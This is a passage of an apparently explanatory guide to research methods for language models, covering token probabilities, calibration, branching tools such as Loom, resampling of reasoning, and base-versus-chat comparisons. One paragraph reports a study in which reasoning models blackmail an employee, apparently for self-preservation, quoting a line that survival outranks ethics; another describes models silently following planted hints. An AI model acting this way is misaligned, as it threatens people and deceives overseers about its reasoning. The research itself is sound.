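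The first token may also not match the answer that follows. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores heavily misrepresented the full responses of instruction-tuned models. The mismatch was greatest on sensitive questions, where the model might refuse. First-token scores also varied more with the format of the prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to changes in the question. For Mistral, the only model it tested whose first tokens matched its written answers, the two methods were about equally robust.

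Both studies tested chat models, which often begin with a polite opening. A base model is less likely to write anything but a letter when its prompt has just given three single-letter answers, but it takes little effort to sample 50 continuations and check whether the letters appear as often as their probabilities predict.

### Finding where a text could have gone another way

Token probabilities can also show where a continuation might have turned out differently. The researcher records the most probable tokens at each position and looks for positions where a token other than the chosen one had a probability over, say, 10%. Many of these will be unimportant choices between synonyms. To find the ones that matter, the researcher swaps in the alternative, runs the model several times from that point and compares the endings.

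In the GPT-3 analogy transcript, for example, a researcher could have read the probability of "not" in each of the four rejections. If that probability had risen towards 1 regardless of the pair, it would have supported the explanation that the repeated pattern determined the answer.

An improbable token can still lead to an equally good answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested this on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K by forcing Gemma4-31B to begin with each of its 20 most probable first tokens. The base model solved 70.0% of the problems when it began with the most probable token and 55.3% with the twentieth. The chat version gave its most probable token a probability of 99.5% and its twentieth about one in three million, yet its accuracy was nearly the same with all 20, so the difference in probability was apparently a matter of style. Only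 running the alternatives can show whether the choice of token affects accuracy.

### Detecting the end of the reasoning

In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell used string probabilities to solve a practical problem. GPT-3 answered hard questions better if it reasoned first, but nobody could predict how long the reasoning would be or whether it would end in a usable answer. They could stop GPT-3 and insert "Thus, the correct answer is" to force an answer, but inserting it too early would cut off the reasoning.

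Their remedy was to measure, after each generated token, how likely that sentence opening would be as the next thing in the text. At position t, the signal is

s(t) = log p("Thus, the correct answer is" | prompt and reasoning up to t)

s(t) is low in the middle of a calculation, where the phrase is a poor continuation, and rises where a writer would normally conclude. When it peaks, the researcher inserts the phrase and lets the model finish the sentence. The software can recognise a peak only after it has passed, so it has to generate a little further and then go back to the peak. Checking only at the ends of sentences saves most of the extra computation, since "Thus" rarely belongs anywhere else.

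The signal depends on the wording. A model that usually concludes with "So it must be" may never give the measured phrase much probability, and the signal will drop once the text has stated an answer in any words. The signal also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct. In the analogy transcript, it would probably have peaked just before GPT-3 wrote "invalid" and "malady". It is also useful to insert the phrase at several earlier points and measure the probabilities of the possible answers. If the final answer already has most of the probability after the first sentence, the later reasoning probably contributed little.

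### What calibration means

A probability is more useful if it matches how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 70%, about 70% are correct, and the same holds at every other level. In the notation of Nakkiran and colleagues, c is the probability of the model's top answer, y is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and perfect calibration means

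E[y − c | c] = 0

Researchers commonly sort answers into bins by confidence and report the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin b) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then answers another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05.

Good calibration doesn't require ability. A model that guesses on four-option questions and gives each guess 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Müller and colleagues point out that the expected calibration error (ECE) can also mislead. If a model reports 80% confidence on every question and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish good answers from bad ones. They therefore print the distribution of scores next to the ECE.

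We can expect pretraining to encourage calibration because poor calibration raises the loss. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its answers on a set of yes-or-no questions but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds such adjustments whenever they are easy to learn.

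When an answer is longer than one token, the adjustment is easy only if the network can predict, before the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is plausible for the capital of France, but much less so for a problem the model solves by writing out several steps. Reinforcement learning also doesn't train on this loss.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plotted the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to A, B, C and D on part of MMLU against accuracy. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, but the post-trained model's points did not. OpenAI concluded that post-training had hurt calibration significantly. The comparison covered one model and one benchmark, and OpenAI did not examine the cause.

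Newer models could be much better calibrated than older ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar confidence were right 55% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the effect of post-training far more widely, in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and treated the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. Many chat models were overconfident.

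Preference optimization may cause miscalibration. The base version of Mistral-7B and a version with only instruction tuning were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained with direct preference optimization on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was significantly miscalibrated. The theory predicts this because preference optimization, unlike instruction tuning, doesn't use the same loss as pretraining, but the evidence comes from only one family of models.

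Reasoning also made even base models poorly calibrated. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples, so they were underconfident. They were well calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately.

The 2026 results are less uniform. Müller and colleagues compared the letter probabilities of base, chat and reasoning-trained models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Instruction tuning worsened the ECE in most families, and many chat models put nearly all their probability on one letter for every question, whether or not that letter was correct. Mistral's models were an exception. Concentrating probability this way is worse than ordinary overconfidence, because rescaling the scores afterwards helps only if better answers still tend to score higher.

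Results for the reasoning-trained models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities collapsed as the chat models' had. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options in their reasoning first, and were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but could not test this without access to the training details.

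The second experiment covered 12 chat and reasoning-trained models and 685,000 long responses. Asking a model for its confidence worked badly, and so did reading the probability it gave to "true" when judging its own answer. The only reliable measure was how often ten independent responses agreed.

That seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that reasoning breaks calibration even when it is measured by sampling. The conflict may be partly due to the choice of metric. Müller and colleagues mainly report the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if a model is consistently underconfident. Agreement between samples is therefore good for ranking a reasoning model's answers, but 70% agreement may not mean a 70% chance of being right.

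Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by taking confidence from the base model instead. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) had the matching base models score answers from five Qwen3 reasoning models, with and without the reasoning. The base models' scores did worse than agreement between samples on every dataset. A base model's good calibration apparently applies to its own answers, and long reasoning from a much stronger model is unlike what it would write.

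### Who exposes token probabilities in late 2026

With downloaded weights, a researcher can read the whole distribution at every position. Hosted models return less. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* offers the log-probability of each generated token and up to 20 alternatives. That is enough for multiple choice, but scoring a text the researcher has written requires the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens. According to the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*, whoever starts a Hugging Face TGI server has to set an option for it to return these.

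Leading chat models now offer less access to log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they switch reasoning off. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got log-probabilities from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but often hit errors when they asked for two or more alternative tokens.

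Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini in July 2025, in Dong's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, but has since withdrawn them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug. Someone who appeared to be on staff replied that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intended. According to the documentation of logprobe, a tool for analysing log-probabilities, Anthropic has no interface for them, but providers including xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek do.

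In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log-probabilities. These values vary between identical requests because the server batches requests and may send them to different GPUs. Over two weeks, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities after the single letter "x" fluctuated around stable averages. A researcher should therefore repeat important measurements and average them.

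The same averages can reveal that a host has changed the model. Chauvin and colleagues compared them over time and could detect as little as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Sending "x" ten times at the start and end of a study is a cheap way to check whether the model changed in between.

Without access to probabilities, a researcher can estimate how likely an answer is by sampling repeatedly and counting how often it appears. With 100 samples, an answer with a true probability of 30% will usually appear between 21 and 39 times. Grouping the samples by meaning lets different wordings of the same answer count together. But the counts depend on the provider's sampling settings, which may be hidden. One user in the GPT-5.2 thread reports that OpenAI had earlier fixed top-p at 0.98 for GPT-5 models, which would remove the rarest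 tokens from every sample. Sampling also can't give the perplexity of an existing document, since the model would almost never reproduce it word for word.

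## Branching: generating and comparing many continuations

Sampling a prompt many times shows how often each outcome occurs, but not where in the text that outcome was settled. To find that point, researchers use branching. They generate several continuations from one place, keep them all, and extend some of them in the same way, which produces a tree of texts with a shared beginning.

### Many texts from one prompt

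Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, describe GPT-3 as a generator of many possible texts, or a "multiverse". They took the word from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in its own branch. The method works without the analogy, since it needs only random sampling that gives different text on each run.

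Branches can differ because the same situation develops in different ways, which Reynolds and McDonell call dynamic multiplicity. Branches can also differ because the prompt left facts unstated and each continuation fills them in differently, which they call interpretational multiplicity. In one continuation of the hospital report, the cause may be a sensor that had been stuck since May, and in another it may be an update from early June. These branches differ in what was already true when the prompt ended, so they show a researcher which facts the prompt left unstated.

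Branching after every fixed number of tokens works badly because at many positions the model gives one token a probability above 99%, and forcing an alternative there produces nonsense. Reynolds and McDonell suggest adaptive branching, which draws different tokens at a position until their probabilities add up to a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a position with one token at 99% almost always gets a single branch, while a position with twenty tokens at 5% each gets eighteen.

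The paper mainly describes the design of a writing tool and reports no measurements of GPT-3. Its evidence comes from five test users, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages. Three reported a new sense of creative freedom. Reynolds and McDonell also found that users became passive when the interface made text easy to generate but hard to edit. This passivity is less of a drawback for a researcher than for a novelist, since every edit adds text that the model didn't write.

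### Inside Loom

janus developed a tool called Loom for this kind of work, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*. Loom's *glossary / ontology* defines its parts. A node holds a segment of text. A child node continues its parent's text, and siblings are different continuations of the same parent. The path from the root, where the tree begins, to any node reads as one ordinary document. To branch from the middle of a segment, Loom splits the node in two and attaches the new branch to the first half. One view displays a single path for reading, and another draws the whole tree.

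The prompt Loom sends to the model may differ from the text on screen. Loom displays the entire path but sends only its last 6,000 characters, so in a long story the title and date can drop out of the prompt while still appearing on screen. A user can also attach hidden "memory" to a node. Anyone who uses Loom for an experiment should record the exact prompt.

Users can edit a node in place or save the edited version as a new sibling. Saving a sibling is better for research because it keeps both versions, each with its own continuations. Editing in place leaves the existing continuations attached to text they weren't generated from.

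Loom can also plot the probabilities of many possible continuations, each a few tokens long, in a view called the block multiverse. According to socketteer, the account that publishes Loom's code, the user writes a prompt, chooses a model, and clicks "Propagate". In the textbook example, "all" would get 44% of the space, and "all the" 34%. Clicking "all" rescales the plot so that this block fills it, and "the" then takes up 77%. The user can also enter a known continuation, and Loom colours its blocks black, which makes it easy to see where a real text departed from the model's most probable tokens. The number of paths multiplies with every token, so the plot is useful for finding where the wording can split, but it can't show whether the stories end differently.

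Several people have built newer versions. *textile*, by deepfates, runs in a browser, generates three branches from a fresh node and exports the whole tree as a file. It gets its models from OpenRouter, and many of those it lists are chat models, so a researcher has to check that a suitable base model is available. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes a version for the note-taking program Obsidian, intended for exploratory work with base models. A third, coloom, dates from June 2026.

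*First Cloth* (2026) prints the first tree made with coloom. gpt-4-base generated it from the prompt "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine." One continuation began with "working", the most probable token at about 15%, and became a romance between a woman and a machine. Another began with "as", at about 2%, and became a story in which a boy helps the loom grow into a computer while an old woman is left alone. The five most probable tokens together had only about 36% of the probability, so many different continuations were plausible.

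The story turned to romance after "working" and to loneliness after "as", but dozens of random draws followed each word, and any of them could have changed the story. Two siblings can suggest where to look, but it takes many more to show that a word made the difference.

### Changing one sentence and counting again

Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes a character in a base model's fiction hide a mistake. The prompt is the start of a story:

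```
Dana found the error at ten to six. The log said that the backup pump had passed its test on Monday, but on Monday the pump had been in pieces on the workshop floor. The inspectors were coming at nine.
```

The researcher generates 100 siblings from the end of this text at temperature 1, without truncation, and sorts them by what Dana does. In 31 she reports the false entry and in 22 she covers it up. In the other 47 she does neither, or the text stops before she decides. (All the counts in this example are invented.)

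Next, the researcher compares the siblings to find the earliest difference that seems to go with the outcome. Twenty of them include an early mention of who signed the entry. Dana covers it up in seven of the eleven where she signed and in one of the nine where her supervisor did. The groups are small and the researcher noticed the pattern after reading the texts, so it is only a reason to test whether the signature matters.

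For the test, the researcher returns to the end of the prompt, adds one sentence about the signature, and generates 100 new siblings for each version. A neutral sentence is the control, since adding any sentence could change the story.

| Sentence added | Reports it | Covers it up | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 22 | 47 |
| "The signature was in blue ink." | 34 | 20 | 46 |
| "The signature was her own." | 24 | 41 | 35 |
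| "The signature was her supervisor's." | 46 | 12 | 42 |

Cover-ups are 29 percentage points more common when Dana signed the entry than when her supervisor did, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 41 points. The control hardly differs from the original. So the signature matters in this story, though we would need other stories with other mistakes to make a claim about the model's fiction in general. Whoever sorts the second batch should use the categories fixed after the first, and should not see which sentence each text followed.

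A single transcript would have shown one decision, but not whether it was typical. Comparing the tree's branches lets a researcher distinguish features that recur across samples from accidents. If Dana never doubts what she saw across the 400 continuations, her lack of doubt is a stable feature of the prompt. A phone call that occurs in only three of them is an accident, even if it becomes important to the plot.

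A tree can also show how early in a story the outcome becomes likely. The researcher takes one story in which Dana covers up the error and generates 100 new continuations from the end of each sentence. Suppose the share of cover-ups is 22% after the prompt, 41% after the sentence about her signature, 45% after she checks that the corridor is empty, and 94% after she takes a pen from the drawer. The cover-up is then nearly certain before Dana writes anything. A reader of the finished story might have taken the empty corridor as the turning point.

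### The reader's own choices

All of this depends on keeping every sibling continuation. Most people who use Loom instead pick the continuation they like best, generate from there and pick again. The finished text then reflects their taste as well as the model's probabilities.

The size of this effect has a simple upper limit. Picking one of k continuations at each of m points can contribute up to

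m × log₂ k bits

of information. One choice among eight is worth at most 3 bits, so ten such choices can add up to 30 bits, enough to single out one path among about a billion. If the siblings are nearly identical, or the reader picks at random, the choices contribute much less. *good ai samples*, on Gwern Branwen's website, also proposes measuring the selection of a model's outputs in bits.

Suppose that at each of the ten points, one continuation in eight is eerie. Without selection, all ten would be eerie about once in a billion runs. But a reader who generates eight continuations at a point has a 66% chance of getting at least one eerie one, and can generate more if there isn't one. If the reader picks an eerie continuation every time, the finished story will be eerie throughout, even though seven in eight of the model's continuations were not.

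The reader's thirty bits equal only about eight typed tokens, since each token carries about 3.6 bits at the perplexity of human text in the GPT-2 experiment. But the reader can contribute all of them at turning points, where they have the most effect.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that janus generated with GPT-3. In it, Professor Quirrell describes magic books that hold many possible stories at once, whose characters know that they exist only on the page. It reads as if GPT-3 were describing itself. Alexander calls it a "rigged demo", because janus spent a long time choosing among branches and picked a favourite, and Alexander then quoted the best parts. The passage shows that GPT-3 could produce such text with help, but it is almost no evidence of how often GPT-3 would do so alone.

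Alexander also reports janus's claim that characters most often begin to suspect they are fictional after GPT-3 makes a mistake, such as giving someone in a Victorian story a cell phone. Curated stories can't settle whether this is true, but a researcher could test it by giving the character a cell phone in half the runs and a pocket watch in the other half, then comparing how often the character questions whether the world is real.

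Selection can also happen by accident. Two trees that coloom made before the one in *First Cloth* no longer exist, because each new test run deleted the previous one. A few of their sentences survive only because someone had quoted them.

janus has published some records of curation, which help readers judge such texts. The introduction to *language ex machina*, an essay generated with OpenAI's code-davinci-002, names the model, gives the opening prompt, and discloses the curation in Loom and the occasional small edits. janus also proposed a measure of curation that, according to notes on socketteer's Loom, depends on the number of options at each decision and the number of decisions.

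A reader who knows both numbers can calculate the upper limit on selection in bits. But the record omits the content of the rejected branches, and it may not count prompts or whole trees that the writer abandoned. Publishing the full tree is better, and so is printing ten unselected continuations of the same prompt beside the chosen text. The problem remains when a model makes the choices. The automatic mode in deepfates' textile uses a model to judge which branch to continue, for up to 25 rounds. With three branches per round, that allows nearly 40 bits of selection based on the model's judgments.

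### Resampling from every point

Software can generate new continuations from every point in a text and count the outcomes, without a person choosing among them. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, using a GPT-3.5 model on seven tasks, most with about 30 examples. They generated one answer by greedy decoding. At each position in that answer, they took every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to a limit of ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. Analysing each original answer this way took about a million tokens, or $2.

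The answer to one film question depended on an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia". From there, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Greedy decoding therefore gave a wrong answer even though sampling produced the right one most often. In a mathematics problem, the leading answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening parenthesis and $504 if it was "by", both of which were wrong.

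Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes in the mix of final answers. They found at least one such change in 63% of the answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of the answers to MMLU questions, 7% of the stories that had to finish with one of two given endings, and none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle.

Thirty samples per token leave a lot of noise. If the true share of an answer is p, the standard error of an estimate from S independent samples is

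√(p(1 − p) / S)

When an answer's share is near one half, its standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 samples and 3.5 with 200. So if the share rises from 40% to 60% between two neighbouring sentences, with 20 samples at each, the rise may be due to chance.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) checked how much this matters. The team collected 1.77 billion tokens from two models with 8 billion parameters, one instruction-tuned and one reasoning-trained, on 100 multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of samples at each point, most of the apparent jumps disappeared and a few sharp ones remained. The noise shrank almost exactly as the formula predicts. So the large forks are real, but someone who resamples each sentence 20 times will also see many false ones.

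They also found a way to get a clean curve with fewer samples. Their software finds the abrupt changes, then pools the counts from neighbouring positions between them. With 30 samples at every fourth token, the instruction-tuned model's pooled curves were as accurate as curves from about 100 samples. Pooling didn't help with the largest forks, where the raw counts were slightly better. Sampling only every 32 tokens effectively missed the forks.

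### Which sentences matter

Long reasoning is easier to study by the sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. From each sentence, they sampled 100 new continuations. They measured a sentence's importance as

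importance(Sᵢ) = KL( answers when a sentence with a different meaning replaces Sᵢ ‖ answers when Sᵢ stays )

where KL is the same measure of difference between probability distributions that developers use as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Leaving out replacements that mean the same thing is important, because the model often writes the same step again in other words.

Sentences that set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier step had the most influence, and calculations had less. In one problem, the task was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning was leading to 20, which counts a leading zero. Sentence 13 set out a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply.

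Bogdan and colleagues also tried stopping the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer. This test made calculations look most important. It missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had chosen a better method by then but not yet carried it out. Inserting "Thus, the correct answer is" at earlier points, as suggested for GPT-3, has the same weakness, since it measures the answer the model would give immediately rather than how the text would continue, which is what branching measures.

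A model may also bring back an idea after the researcher removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how many times they had to resample a sentence before its content stopped coming back. They studied four reasoning models in a scenario where models sometimes blackmail an employee, apparently to protect themselves. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts. Their absence barely changed the rate of blackmail, though a reader of one transcript would probably have taken the line about survival as the motive. Statements of a plan had a larger effect.

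The same study is relevant to choosing the sentence in Dana's story. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Some were handwritten or came from other transcripts, and others the model itself had produced at that point. The handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly had effects near zero, while some of the model's own sentences eliminated blackmail. Handwritten sentences often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. The researcher should therefore take the sentences about the signature from the first batch of siblings where possible, even if their wording matches less neatly.

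Some influences on a model's answer build up gradually, and a researcher who looks only for a single turning point would miss them. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual.

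To study how a model judged job applicants, they used a broader design. They generated 500 transcripts for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences across transcripts. Remarks that a candidate's earlier job had been more senior tended to lead to rejection. This design gives researchers less information about any one transcript but more about the usual effect of a kind of sentence, which is often what they set out to learn.

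None of these studies resampled text from a base model. Base models often spread their probability more widely, so their texts may fork more often. The same method could test this without changes.

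## Comparing a base model with its chat version

To learn what post-training changed, researchers give the same task to a matched pair, a base model and the chat model made from it, and count the same feature in both outputs. They need both because the base model's output alone can't show the change.

### Setting up the comparison

Both models must come from the same line of training, and a similar name doesn't guarantee this. For example, Ai2 made the Instruct version of Olmo 3 from a checkpoint it had already tuned on reasoning traces, so comparing it with the base model measures the effect of both rounds of tuning. If the developer has published the intermediate checkpoints, the researcher can compare each stage with the one before it.

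It is hard to give the two models equivalent prompts, because a bare request suits the chat model but not the base model. If each model gets the format that suits it, the prompts differ as well as the weights. Researchers can solve this by running the chat model twice, once in its chat template and once on the document given to the base model.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran all three conditions. They told models to answer at random with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and repeated each of five such tasks 200 times. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and observed shares. In this example, a model that always answers A has an error of ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3.

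| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt with three examples | 0.198 | 0.236 |
| Tuned model, same plain prompt | 0.459 | 0.317 |
| Tuned model, chat template without examples | 0.540 | 0.321 |

For Qwen, the change in weights accounts for about three quarters of the total gap (0.261 of 0.342). The rest comes from the template or the missing examples, which changed together. For OLMo, the weights account for nearly all of it.

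The template can matter more when the task is open-ended. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models nine tasks with and without their chat templates. Outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. One model, asked 1,024 times for a random news item, wrote mostly about science with the template but also covered sport, health and politics without it. Replacing the template's special tokens with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even plain "user" and "assistant" labels reduced it. A chat model without its template may also drift into other kinds of document, so a researcher should check that the extra variety comes from outputs that still do the task.

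The sampling settings should be the same for both models, preferably temperature 1 without truncation. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran every model at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, although the recommended temperature for their base model was 1. The comparison is fair because every model had the same settings, but these settings cut off more of a broad distribution than of a narrow one, so they probably make the gap in diversity look smaller.

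Both models also need the same number of samples, length limit and scoring rules. Some researchers clean the data by deleting exact duplicates before measuring diversity, which hides part of the repetition they are trying to detect.

### The coin flip

Marks and colleagues compared a base model with its chat version to test whether an assistant's preferences affect text outside its own replies. In their example, a user says a coin will decide between two tasks. Heads means calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks. Tails means writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The user's message stops just as the coin lands, and the model has to continue it.

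Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The remaining 11% went to other continuations.

The full experiment paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones and used each pair twice, with heads and tails swapped the second time, for a total of 50 prompts. Marks and colleagues read the probabilities of the two words directly and rescaled them to sum to one. The chat model gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability across these prompts, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

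Swapping the sides rules out a simple bias towards the word "heads". The result is surprising because post-training mostly teaches a model to write the assistant's turns, and this text is the user's. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text.

In the example they print, however, the disliked task is also dangerous. The model may have learned to avoid text that leads towards poisoning people, regardless of which harmless tasks it prefers. Repeating the experiment with pairs of harmless tasks would separate these explanations. Outside researchers can't do this for Claude's base model, but they could run the same experiment on an open base model and its chat version, after measuring which tasks the chat version prefers.

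### The poem that became a notebook

In other cases, a chat model without its template behaves like a base model. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, it closed a quotation mark and completed the file of a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code and text, instead of writing a poem. The completion even specified that the notebook used Python 3.12.7.

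This is a plausible continuation, since a programmer might well have typed that request into a notebook as a test. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar in a normal chat. It wrote the rest of a Python script for calling Anthropic's models when the user's message was only `{prompt}`, a placeholder that programmers replace with real text.

These single outputs don't show how common such behaviour is, but they do show that a model can still predict documents after extensive post-training. The coin flip and another of the essay's examples show that post-training changes those predictions. In the second example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a plain document that began as instructions for making anthrax, and it changed the subject every time. A chat model without its template is therefore a poor substitute for an unpublished base model. It may write a convincing notebook and still differ in the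 behaviour a researcher wants to study.

### Imitating human speakers

Developers often test chatbots on simulated users, usually chat models told to play the user. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models do this better. They took about 4,200 contexts from five collections of dialogue: Reddit threads, two sets of conversations between people and chatbots, and two sets in which people book services or plan a trip. Each model wrote eight versions of the next human message.

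The paper lists seven matched pairs and reports results for six. Base models received the conversation up to the next speaker's label, while chat models received the same conversation with instructions to continue as the user.

The comparison used three main measures. Perplexity shows how surprising a text is to the model. MAUVE compares the whole collection of model messages with the human ones, by grouping messages with similar meanings and checking whether both collections fill the groups in similar proportions. A score of 1 means that the two are indistinguishable. The Vendi score estimates how many of the eight messages differ in meaning. These are some of the results on Reddit:

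| Model | Perplexity of human text | Perplexity of its own text | MAUVE | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B, chat | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

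The post-trained Qwen models predicted their own messages very well and human messages poorly. Mistral's chat model stayed much closer to its base, so the size of the effect depends on how a developer does the post-training. Kang and colleagues say the base models predict human text and their own about equally well, which is roughly true on Reddit but less so elsewhere. On one set of chatbot conversations, Mistral's base model had a perplexity of 3.6 on human messages and 9.0 on its own.

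In one of the trip-planning dialogues, the simulated user had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating, and the other speaker opened by asking how they were. The human and the base model both answered that they were fine. The chat model said it was good, then immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Chat models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. A chatbot tested only on users simulated by chat models would get little practice at finding out what people want.

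One exception to the base models' lead was in the booking dialogues, where the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B had a slightly higher MAUVE score than its base, 0.75 against 0.71. The study never ran the chat models on the base models' plain prompts, so some of the gaps between them may come from the instructions or the template.

Base models also failed in ways that chat models rarely do. They sometimes wrote replies that didn't belong in the conversation, and over long dialogues they could lose track of what the speaker wanted. In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot whether it was ChatGPT 4 and got an evasive answer. The real user then asked which version it was, while Mistral's base model, writing in the user's place, produced "How can we make you the me?"

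To reduce such failures, Kang and colleagues built a tandem system in which a base model writes several candidate messages and a chat model picks one, which it must copy word for word. The best version used Mistral's base model to write and Qwen3-14B to choose. In the booking dialogues, the researchers labelled what each message did, such as requesting or giving information, and compared sequences of three messages with human ones. On a scale where 0 means identical, the tandem system scored 0.28, Mistral's base model 0.33, and Qwen3-14B alone 0.39.

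In exchange, the tandem system lost some variety, with a Vendi score of 5.4 on Reddit compared with 6.2 for Mistral's base model alone. When Qwen3-14B both wrote and judged the candidates, the score was 3.1, so most of the variety came from the base model. Results also depend on which model writes the candidates. With Qwen3-14B's base model as the writer, the MAUVE score on the booking dialogues was 0.40, well below the 0.71 that model scored alone.

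*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that used psychology experiments instead of conversations. It collected 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 participants and measured how much probability models gave to each person's actual response. Base models did better in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning-trained ones. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

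Greater certainty can't fully explain why the models predicted people less well after post-training. Greater certainty alone wouldn't have changed how often their top answers matched people's answers, but they matched less often. Not all further training has this effect, since a model fine-tuned on human responses predicted people better, even on tasks it hadn't trained on.

### Mode collapse

The narrowing in these results is called mode collapse. Post-trained models tend to return a few similar answers where a base model would give many different ones. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, gives examples such as models that end up rhyming when asked for unrhymed poetry. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

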